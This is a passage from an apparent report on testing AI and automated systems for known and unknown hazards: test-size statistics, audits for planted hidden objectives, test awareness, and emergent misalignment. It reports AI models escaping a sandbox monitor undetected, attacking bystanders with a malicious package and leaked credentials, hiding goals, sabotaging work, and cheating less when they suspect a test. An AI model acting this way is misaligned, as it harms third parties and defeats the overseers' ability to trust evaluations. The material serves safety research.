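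The burden of proof matters most for hazards that nobody has studied. Suppose there is no data on how the note-writing tool handles interpreted consultations. If a regulator has to prove danger before it can act, the vendor can keep selling the tool for those consultations. If the vendor has to prove safety, it must test the tool on them or exclude them. The second rule gives the work of testing to the organisation that can most easily do it, and removes any advantage a company might gain from leaving hazards unstudied.

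However, the proposal cannot make claim 1 provable, because a developer can show that it searched carefully for hazards but not that none remain. A regulator that insisted on proof would have to refuse every system. In practice, the regulator would have to decide how much searching is enough, and weigh the harm a system might do against the benefits lost by delaying it. A strict rule could also encourage the kind of paperwork that failed to protect the Nimrod's crew.

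Regulators would also need enough skilled staff to read what developers sent them. The DeepMind review took four person-months to produce a first response to one argument about one kind of risk, and by the time it appeared, the period the argument covered had ended.

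## Testing mitigations against known risks

One claim in the safety case for the note-writing tool was that each listed hazard's mitigation works as well as the vendor recorded in its log. Developers usually support such claims with tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for instance, describes static evaluations, which are fixed sets of test tasks, as the company's measure of known risks. A pass means little unless the reader knows what counted as a failure, how many chances the system had to fail and whether the test resembled real use.

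### From a listed risk to a test

A tester first needs to define the failure precisely enough that two people would count it the same way. For the allergy warning, a failure might be a case where the patient mentions an allergy, the draft note leaves it out and no warning appears before the doctor signs the note.

Some failures are hard to recognise even with a good recording. Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its software predicts a collision, and the manufacturer needs to know how often the car brakes for no reason. In a simulation, engineers can rerun the scene without the braking and see whether the car crashes. They also replay recordings of real drives through new software, but the software's decisions can't change the recording, so the replay doesn't show what would have happened if the car had acted on them. Without fixed rules for judging these cases, a team could improve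 its results by calling every doubtful braking justified. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) proposes rules for sorting brakings into justified and false ones, and suggests combining them with human judgement.

Automated counting adds its own errors. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a monitoring program to find attempts by models to cheat in its tests, and checked the program against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds because the program may miss some attempts.

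The tester also needs an acceptance criterion and a large enough sample. Suppose the vendor decides that the warning may miss at most one omitted allergy in ten. Test T-31 could not have shown that the warning meets this criterion, whatever the result, because the tool left out the allergy in only 20 consultations. A warning that misses one omission in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the vendor would need 29 omissions and no misses. The warning missed 4 of the 20, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 6% to 44%.

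The vendor could create more test cases by deliberately deleting allergies from drafts. The sample would still have to represent the hospital's operating conditions, which here mainly means using patient records with as many gaps as the hospital's real records, because all four misses came from records that lacked the allergy. Before anyone sees a result, the vendor should also write down how many trials it will run and how many misses it will tolerate.

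### How many clean trials are enough

A car maker might accept one unintended emergency braking per 10 million kilometres. In the ISO 21448 example that Betschinske and colleagues work through, the software may brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end crashes.

Write *A* for the acceptable rate and *d* for the distance driven in the test. If unintended brakings happen independently and at a constant rate *A*, the expected number in the test is *A* × *d*. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of seeing none:

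P(no events) = e^(−*A* × *d*)

The car maker wants a car at the limit to have only a small chance, α, of passing by luck. Setting the probability equal to α and solving for *d* gives the required distance:

*d* = −ln(α) / *A*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the car must drive about 30 million kilometres without a single unintended braking. Betschinske and colleagues note that the ISO example uses only 67% confidence, which would cut the distance to about 11 million kilometres, while 99% would raise it to 46 million.

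A confidence of 95% means that a car exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, and a worse car would fail more often. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough. A good car can also fail, because even one that brakes without cause a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 30 million kilometres.

The car maker can reduce a good car's chance of failing from 26% to 8% by allowing one event. The probability of seeing at most one event is e^(−*A* × *d*) × (1 + *A* × *d*), which falls to 0.05 when *A* × *d* is about 4.74, so the required distance rises to about 47 million kilometres.

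Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests on a chatbot and finds no harmful answers. At 95% confidence, the failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, that rate would produce 30,000 harmful answers daily. That limit assumes the developer recognises every harmful answer. If the developer's grading program misses half of them, the failure rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000.

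### When the calculation does not hold

These figures are valid only if the trials are independent, the sample is representative and the system stays the same. Chatbot tests can violate all three conditions. A developer might generate its 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals. If the model responds the same way to every version of a prompt, the developer has in effect run only 100 trials, and the failure rate may be as high as 3%.

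Real users may write in languages that the testers don't speak, or have conversations that last for hours. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that hand-written or synthetic prompts can be narrow and unrepresentative, and suggest supplementing them with real conversations. A developer that changes its model every month would also have to repeat the test each time.

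When the sample is representative, this kind of test can detect some unknown risks. The car maker counts every unintended braking during its 30 million kilometres, including any caused by a reflection that no engineer had thought of. This is why ISO 21448 recommends long road tests for unknown hazardous scenarios. However, the test only covers the hazard that the car maker chose to count. If the braking software also drained the battery and left drivers stranded, 30 million kilometres without unintended braking would not reveal it.

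Extending a test after a bad result weakens it. Suppose the car maker plans a test that requires 30 million kilometres with no events, sees one, and decides to continue to 47 million and allow one. Under either rule alone, a car at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, but combining them raises that to 7.6% because the car gets a second attempt. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that it undermines the test's intended guarantee.

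AI developers can make a similar mistake by testing many versions of a model. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, discusses a developer that runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and uses the results to guide the training. The developer apparently continues until a snapshot passes enough of the tests, though its published account does not state this rule. If 20 inadequate snapshots each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Real snapshots resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. But a model trained towards the tests can also learn to pass them without behaving better elsewhere. A developer can limit both problems by keeping some tests aside until it has chosen the version to release.

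### Failure rates too low to test

Halving the acceptable failure rate doubles the testing needed to demonstrate it, and for some systems that much testing is impossible. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of flight-control computers may aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand computers running continuously. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computers vote on each answer. Engineers cannot multiply the programs' failure rates to get the combined rate, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

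Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini derived a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of *t* / (*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million.

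In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet could cover it much faster, but the public would be sharing the road with those cars before the testing was complete.

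Chatbot developers can run many more trials, since a test conversation costs far less than a day's driving. Ten million clean tests would reduce the possible number of harmful answers in the earlier example from 30,000 a day to about 30. It is harder for developers to choose prompts that resemble real use and to find a reliable way to grade ten million answers.

### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt looked for ways to reduce the amount of test driving. The car supplier Continental funded their work. They rated ten approaches on whether the reduction can be measured, how far the approach threatens the validity of the result, what is still missing before engineers can use it, and how much engineers must know about the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective. All ten approaches had missing steps or other substantial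 shortcomings, and none could fully replace tests on real roads. Seven of them appear below.

| Approach | Why it could save driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for harmless events | Many false brakings cause no crash, so a higher rate is acceptable | The share that causes crashes may differ between systems |
| Splitting the failure into steps | Engineers can measure a more frequent step, such as a false prediction of a collision | Data from an older car may not apply to the new one |
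| Redundant channels | Each of two independent sensors can meet a looser target | The sensors may share a weakness |
| More demanding routes | Failures show up sooner | Nobody has shown how to convert the result back to ordinary driving |
| Extrapolating from near misses | Near misses are more common than failures | The estimate depends heavily on how engineers define "near" |
| Replaying recorded drives | A software change needs no new driving | Old recordings may not match new sensors |
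| Staged or simulated scenarios | Engineers can arrange rare situations | No accepted threshold exists for how many scenarios are enough |

The method that allows for harmless events received the best ratings. Suppose another car is close behind in a third of false brakings, and its driver fails to stop in time in a quarter of those cases. Then one false braking in twelve causes a crash. If the car maker accepts one crash per 10 million kilometres, it can accept twelve false brakings over the same distance, and the required test shrinks from 30 million to 2.5 million kilometres. The shorter test is reliable only if both fractions are accurate, and both would be too low if the car tended to brake falsely in dense traffic.

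Extrapolating from near misses also looks promising. In earlier studies that the review discusses, engineers used it to estimate collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics, with far less driving than the standard test needs. *Sequential testing* lets a car maker check the data as they come in and carry on after an event without starting again, but its benefit is limited. To finish in less than the standard test's minimum distance at 99% confidence, the car maker would have to accept about a 92% chance of rejecting a car that is good enough.

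Prior evidence is a more direct reply to the classic arguments. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to an engineer who starts with no opinion, but most engineers know something about a system before they test it. They may have a proof that part of the code is correct, or a long record from a similar product. Suppose the previous version of the braking software covered 20 million kilometres without an unintended braking. The car maker needs only 10 million more if it counts that record in full, or 20 million more if it counts each old kilometre as half a new one.

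The answer therefore depends on how much the old record should count, and Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for deciding this. They warn that even a small change to a system can greatly change its behaviour. There is also more than one way to represent having no opinion statistically. One widely used option, *Jeffreys' prior*, gives more initial weight to very low failure rates and would cut the required distance from 30 million to about 19 million kilometres without any new evidence. They recommend treating all rates as equally likely at the start, which leaves the distance at 30 million.

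### What tests of mitigations have found

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports trials of a last-resort brake for sudden intrusions that an automated vehicle's main system cannot process in time. In trials where something crossed the vehicle's path, there were 34,663 avoidable collisions. The brake responded to 26,276 of them and missed 24.2%. In trials where the vehicle ahead braked, the last-resort brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, or about 0.05%. The combined miss rate of 4.8% is far from the rate for either kind of trial.

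The designers accepted the misses in return for fewer false alarms. The software usually waits for several consecutive sensor scans before it brakes. It braked needlessly in 799 (1.12%) of 71,497 crossing trials that would not have ended in a collision. How often this would happen on the road depends on how common such crossings are. If a vehicle met one every 100 kilometres, it would brake needlessly about once every 9,000 kilometres, more than a thousand times the rate in the earlier example. Only 18 of the trials with a braking vehicle ahead required no braking, and the brake acted in 4 of them, so the false alarm rate for that situation is almost unknown.

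Whether a 24% miss rate is tolerable for a backup depends on how often the main system fails at the same moment. If the main system missed 1% of crossings and the backup failed independently, together they would miss about 0.24%. But a child running out from behind a van could easily cause both to fail, and the backup would then add much less protection than this calculation suggests.

Mitigations for AI agents can have high miss rates too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of a monitor for agents that try to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor had access to an agent's actions but not its written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the results for the least protected simulated sandbox in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards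 switched off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs.

The 45% rate of undetected escape excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Newer models evaded the monitor more often, so a developer cannot assume that a miss rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

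Safeguards against misuse need a different measure because attackers choose what to type. A content filter might stop 99.9% of a random sample of harmful requests and still be of little use once somebody finds a wording that always gets past it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also measures how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of skilled work would deter a casual user but not a determined group, and the first person to succeed can publish the method for others to use.

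### Measuring a substitute for the risk

A test with a large sample and a fair pass rule can still measure the wrong thing. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a paper by two NVIDIA engineers, tests how well a driving model copes with disturbed camera images. The engineers added noise, fog or changes in brightness to 1,996 clips of real driving, which gave 15,968 disturbed versions. For each version, they compared the path the model planned with the path the car had taken. The model passed a level of noise if its average error grew by less than 15%.

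By this measure the model could tolerate noise up to level 50 on average, on a scale that ended at 70, but the limit varied by manoeuvre. The model passed even at level 70 at junctions and stop signals, because traffic lights stand out in a noisy picture. The limit was only 30 for nudging to the right around an obstacle, although that result came from just seven clips.

The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than when keeping in lane, but its failures at stop signals were more often severe. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the cases in which noise changed the model's written explanation of its driving and sorted them by how far the planned path moved. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9% when keeping in lane.

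Distance from the original path is only a substitute for danger. Deviating by two metres into an empty lane is less dangerous than deviating by half a metre into a cyclist. Priyadershi and Frtunikj had no data on collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules, and they say that their severity label stands in for these outcomes. The 15% allowance also permits the largest increase in error where the model was already least accurate. Without any disturbance, its average error was 1.31 metres when keeping in lane and 3.11 metres when turning right, so the rule permits about 20 extra centimetres in the first case and 47 in the second.

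Asking a language model what it would do, instead of testing what it does, can mislead. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident during an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model frequently attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A test based on such questions would have credited the model with knowing that the attack was harmful, without revealing that it would attack anyway.

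### When the model notices the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises that it may be under test. This recognition, called *test awareness*, can come from signs such as an odd file name or a scenario that seems too convenient. OpenAI has acknowledged that test awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

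In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, 凤凰网 reports. If the chatbot developer's 10,000 clean tests had the same share, only 400 would show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. The failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 3 in 400, which allows 750,000 harmful answers a day instead of 30,000. This is a worst case, since a model can wonder about a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

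Anthropic has tried to find out how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. The company uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judges whether signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the second model found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

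Developers can check whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested by running the same task with and without that cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Some runs added a line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut cheating from 34% to 7%. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a developer that tested only with such a line could underestimate how often the model cheats without it, in this case by a factor of almost five.

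Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work, such as when they met a warning or restriction partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model might wrongly assume that the testers want it to finish the task no matter what, and so ignore a warning it would normally follow.

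Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This may help explain peralice's result, because the extra line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. A developer that records only whether a model suspects a test would miss what the model thinks the test rewards, which is more important.

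Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid, and a model that reaches this conclusion through bad reasoning in a test could do the same in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that a failure rate may be too high if the model misunderstood the test. Even so, a single failure shows that the model can behave that way. If a model had worked out what the testers wanted, passing every test is only weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

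Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. AISI built an environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and found that models voiced suspicion that they were being tested much less often than in Petri, the open-source tool AISI had started from. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use avoids this problem, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference directly. The comparison is possible only for behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary work, so it would help little with a model that has not yet had an opportunity to do serious damage.

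## Searching for risks that are not on the list

A tester who runs T-31 knows in advance to count missing allergy warnings. In an *open-ended search*, the searcher explores the system and decides along the way what counts as a problem. For example, a searcher might hold a consultation through an interpreter and notice that the resulting note omits the "not" from "does not take blood thinners". Such searches can uncover an unknown risk before anybody is hurt, but few AI companies commit to them in their safety frameworks.

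Many searches for unlisted risks are less open-ended than they look. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, uses one language model to invent situations for the model being tested and another to grade the transcripts. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta et al., 2026) explains that Petri comes with 111 starting instructions and by default grades 38 aspects of behaviour, which concern misconduct such as deception. If a model secretly favoured one brand of soft drink, none of the default grades would cover it. Anyone who runs Petri unchanged is therefore still working from a list, though a long one written by someone else.

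### Who searches and how a finding reaches the list

| Method | Who searches | Usual access | When the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Specialists inside or outside the company | Versions not yet released, sometimes with safeguards off | When the contract or the time before release runs out |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who wants the reward | The product that customers use | When the company closes the scheme |
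| Automated auditing | A language model, with people reading its results | Conversation, sometimes also the model's internal activity | When the auditor has used up its budget |
| Generated scenarios | Software that invents situations | A simulation of the system | After a fixed number of scenarios |

The access red teamers get affects what they can find and what the company can do about it. Anthropic let the British and American government AI testing institutes try several versions of its jailbreak filter before release, which gave the company time to fix weaknesses between versions. Red teamers can also find problems by accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Claude Mythos 5's attempts to attack real people came to light in a routine evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI was measuring what the models could do and was not looking for attacks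 on bystanders.

In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. This can attract people with different languages, jobs and habits from its staff, but the payment rules limit what they look for. If the vendor of a note-writing tool pays for reports of leaked recordings but not of wrong notes, an interpreter who notices that a note has left out the word "not" has little reason to report it. People also seldom report what they tried without success, so the vendor cannot tell whether a month without reports means the tool is sound or nobody looked.

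A report of a strange event needs further testing before it can become an entry in a hazard log. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a case study in which injected instructions persisted throughout an AI agent's sessions, and the agent did not recognise them as planted. A case like this shows that a failure can happen, but not how often or under what conditions. To find out what triggers its error, the note-writing vendor would have to repeat the interpreted consultation, then vary the language, the speaker and the drug.

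The vendor also has to decide how broadly to describe the hazard. An engineer may fix only one phrase if the entry reads "drops 'not' before 'blood thinners'", but will check allergies and symptoms too if it reads "reverses statements made through an interpreter". Once the entry has a severity rating, an owner, a mitigation and a repeatable test, the vendor can treat it like any other known risk.

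### Blind experiments with planted flaws

No real model comes with a complete list of its flaws, so researchers test auditors by planting a flaw in a model without telling the auditors what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and trained it to conceal that objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective.

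With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A team also cannot play the same game twice, because it would already know the answer. Success also depends on what access a team has to the model. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), people who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Anthropic ran a blind test of its pre-release audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does this job in the company's real audits then had two hours to judge the models. The researcher classified all five correctly and was over 97%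 confident in identifying the saboteurs.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three. It had produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two and had usually flagged them in its grades for individual transcripts, but the software lost this evidence when it averaged thousands of grades and wrote an overall summary. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, which is a sensible way to look for rare but serious behaviour.

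This game was easy in some respects, because the researcher knew that the problem was sabotage and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide it. The researcher raised no false alarms, but only two models were harmless, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

### How well automated auditors do

Automated auditors can repeat a game many times because each run starts without any memory of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained every model not to confess, and told Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator, that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the investigator made ten guesses.

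The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied snippets of text, not formatted as a chat, for the model under investigation to continue. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

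Extra information sometimes made the investigator perform worse. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of Petri's transcripts. Runs that used the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of those runs used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. A ready-made list of risks can narrow a human team's search in a similar way.

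These figures don't measure false alarms, because a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, even if the other nine were wrong. A developer with a real model would have to look into all ten.

Talaei and colleagues do report false alarms. They gave small models a preference for owls or Fanta that appeared only when the subject came up. The auditors knew they were looking for a preference, but not which one. Each auditor had 30 separate sessions with each model, and Petri used instructions rewritten for this task.

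| Auditor | Found the owl preference | Found the Fanta preference |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | 37% of sessions | 33% |
| AuditBench's investigator | 13% | 17% |
| Petri, after amplification | 70% | 100% |
| AuditBench's investigator, after amplification | 30% | 67% |

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method that can expose a hidden behaviour even when testers don't know what triggers it, though so far only in controlled settings. To amplify a preference, the researchers attached a small add-on to the unmodified model and trained the add-on to imitate the suspect model. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learns the strongest and most consistent one. The preference then shows up in ordinary conversation. The method requires access to the unmodified model, and the researchers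 think it works partly because the add-on resembles the way they planted the preference.

In about a quarter of sessions, the auditors reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. A buyer who treated any single report as a detection would almost certainly get this false alarm at least once in 30 sessions. Talaei and colleagues therefore look for a preference that recurs across sessions, but recurrence alone may not distinguish a planted preference from a false alarm. Petri named owls 11 times in 30 sessions with the owl model, and a false conclusion that appears in a quarter of sessions would come up seven or eight times.

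The buyer could also audit the original model. If it appears to favour nuclear power just as much, the later training did not cause the preference. But the original model might really have that preference, in which case the report is not a false alarm. Experiments that score auditors on finding planted flaws cannot count the discovery of a natural one as a success.

A low score may also reflect the auditor's instructions. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026) used Petri to look for three named behaviours in coding agents, including cheating on impossible tasks. They varied what the auditor was given while keeping the suspect models the same. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration cut the average cheating score for one pair of models from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. Giving it records of the suspect model's performance on a related benchmark raised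 another pair's score from 1.7 to 6.1, and the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the rise. There was no consistent effect for the other two behaviours, but a developer that gets a clean result should still try different instructions before believing it.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Success in these games may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so a behaviour planted this way may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. The searchers also know that a flaw exists, so they never have to decide whether to give up. The games are also limited to flaws that somebody has already imagined, because a researcher has to plant them.

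Some natural flaws may be easier to find, since nobody has trained the model to conceal them. For example, anyone who listened to a consultation that used an interpreter and then read the note could see the note-writing tool's mistakes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives recent examples of natural flaws. It covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to reach a security company's database.

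Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

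The company also searched its records for similar incidents, a type of failure it already knew about. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch that contained the fourth incident. For a wider scan, the company started with 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review them. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

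Anthropic does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. It identified two problems, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and had already reported milder cases of both. If Anthropic is right, the hazards were on its list, but it had underestimated how severe they could be.

Companies also use their searches as evidence that nothing serious remains hidden. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in its models, partly because of the company's own alignment assessment. The cybersecurity incidents do not refute this, because auditors could miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual situations and still notice one that affects everything a model does. For misalignment that depends on context, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. This claim is harder to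 support with an audit, since the auditor has to think of the right context.

### Generated scenarios

Software can try far more situations than a person could think up. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles around a circular room, in order, without hitting obstacles. One language model generates layouts, another critiques them, and a simulator runs the robot through each. If the robot does badly, the software generates similar layouts; otherwise, it generates different ones.

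Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts made this way with 512 from each of two random methods, and ran the robot through every layout 50 times. The robot failed more often in the layouts from the language models. In one of those layouts, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, it had 89 collisions over the 50 runs, ran out of time in 15 and went to a wrong tile in 7.

The comparison somewhat favours the language models. They usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, while the random methods varied the numbers, so some of the models' layouts were harder simply because they were fuller. The models also occasionally exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, which took the robot outside its operating conditions. A random method that always used the maximum numbers would be a fairer baseline.

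Hodge and colleagues accurately describe such a discovery as moving a scenario from area 3 of ISO 21448 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous). The hazard itself was already listed, since the robot's requirements demanded zero collisions, and the search found new triggers for it. Finding these triggers is useful because engineers can retrain the robot on the layouts where it fails. But the software scores only things like collisions, wrong tiles and time, so it cannot detect a kind of harm that nobody has programmed it to measure.

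When obstacles box the robot in, it sometimes pushes one out of the way. The paper mentions this behaviour only in passing, but it is the closest thing to a new hazard. A collision count includes it as just another bump, so it took a person to recognise it as a separate problem. In a warehouse, a robot that pushes its way out could bring down a shelf.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* was a new kind of hazard. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) finished language models to write insecure code that nobody had asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice or acting deceptively.

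Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and others on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither group showed the wider misbehaviour. The educational control is more informative because those models also learned to write insecure code. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misbehaviour, and the context in which the model supplied it mattered.

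Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). A developer with that risk on its list would have checked whether the model still refused, but would have had no particular reason to ask a model trained on insecure code for everyday advice. Betley and colleagues could see how that training affected the model's other answers only because they asked questions unrelated to it.

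Later researchers have found the effect in different families and sizes of model and with several training methods, but it is uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could be used to predict how badly it would later do on particular questions. A developer might use this to decide which questions to test first.

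Emergent misalignment may also be preventable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same pattern to an untouched model produced broad misalignment. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause this misalignment in the model studied.

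Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation, summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, is that a model can learn "behave badly" more easily and stably than "behave badly only when writing code". Measurement is also unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the usual score for the same answers, and that the score can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark instead measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one. Developers can now put emergent misalignment on their lists and test for it, but they still have to decide what to count as misalignment.

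### When to stop searching

No amount of searching can prove that no hazards remain, so a common objection to open-ended search is that it never ends. A developer can still decide in advance when further searching is no longer worth the effort. The experiments above usually stopped at a fixed budget, such as 25,000 tokens, two hours or 512 layouts, but a search that stops this way may end while it is still finding new hazards quickly.

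The developer could instead track how often the search finds something new. Suppose the note-writing vendor decides to stop after 300 consecutive sessions without a new serious hazard. By the calculation used for the car maker's test drives, the vendor could then say with 95% confidence that the chance of another such session revealing one is below about 1%. The actual confidence is a little lower, because the vendor keeps testing until it gets such a run and so has several chances to get one by luck.

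The rule assumes that the sessions without a discovery are independent and that later sessions will be like them. Ten English-speaking testers might find nothing new in 300 sessions because they have run out of ideas, and an interpreter might then find three hazards in a morning. The vendor should restart the count whenever it brings in a new kind of tester, gives testers more access or changes the model. It should also check that the testers are still trying new things, since discoveries can also stop because testers are bored.

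The rule also works only if searchers recognise a hazard when they see one and the system behaves normally during the search. A model that detects the search could produce a long quiet run by behaving well. Even if the model behaves normally, 300 sessions are unlikely to reveal a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 consultations, however severe it is. A team that had asked Betley's models only for computer code could have completed a quiet run without seeing the malicious advice.

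## Estimating what remains unknown and designing for it

A vendor that stops searching for hazards has probably missed some, but it can use the ones it found to estimate roughly how many. Statisticians have two methods for doing this, one from counting wild animals and the other from wartime codebreaking. Neither method can identify the missing hazards, so engineers also design systems to limit harm whatever its cause.

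### Comparing two lists

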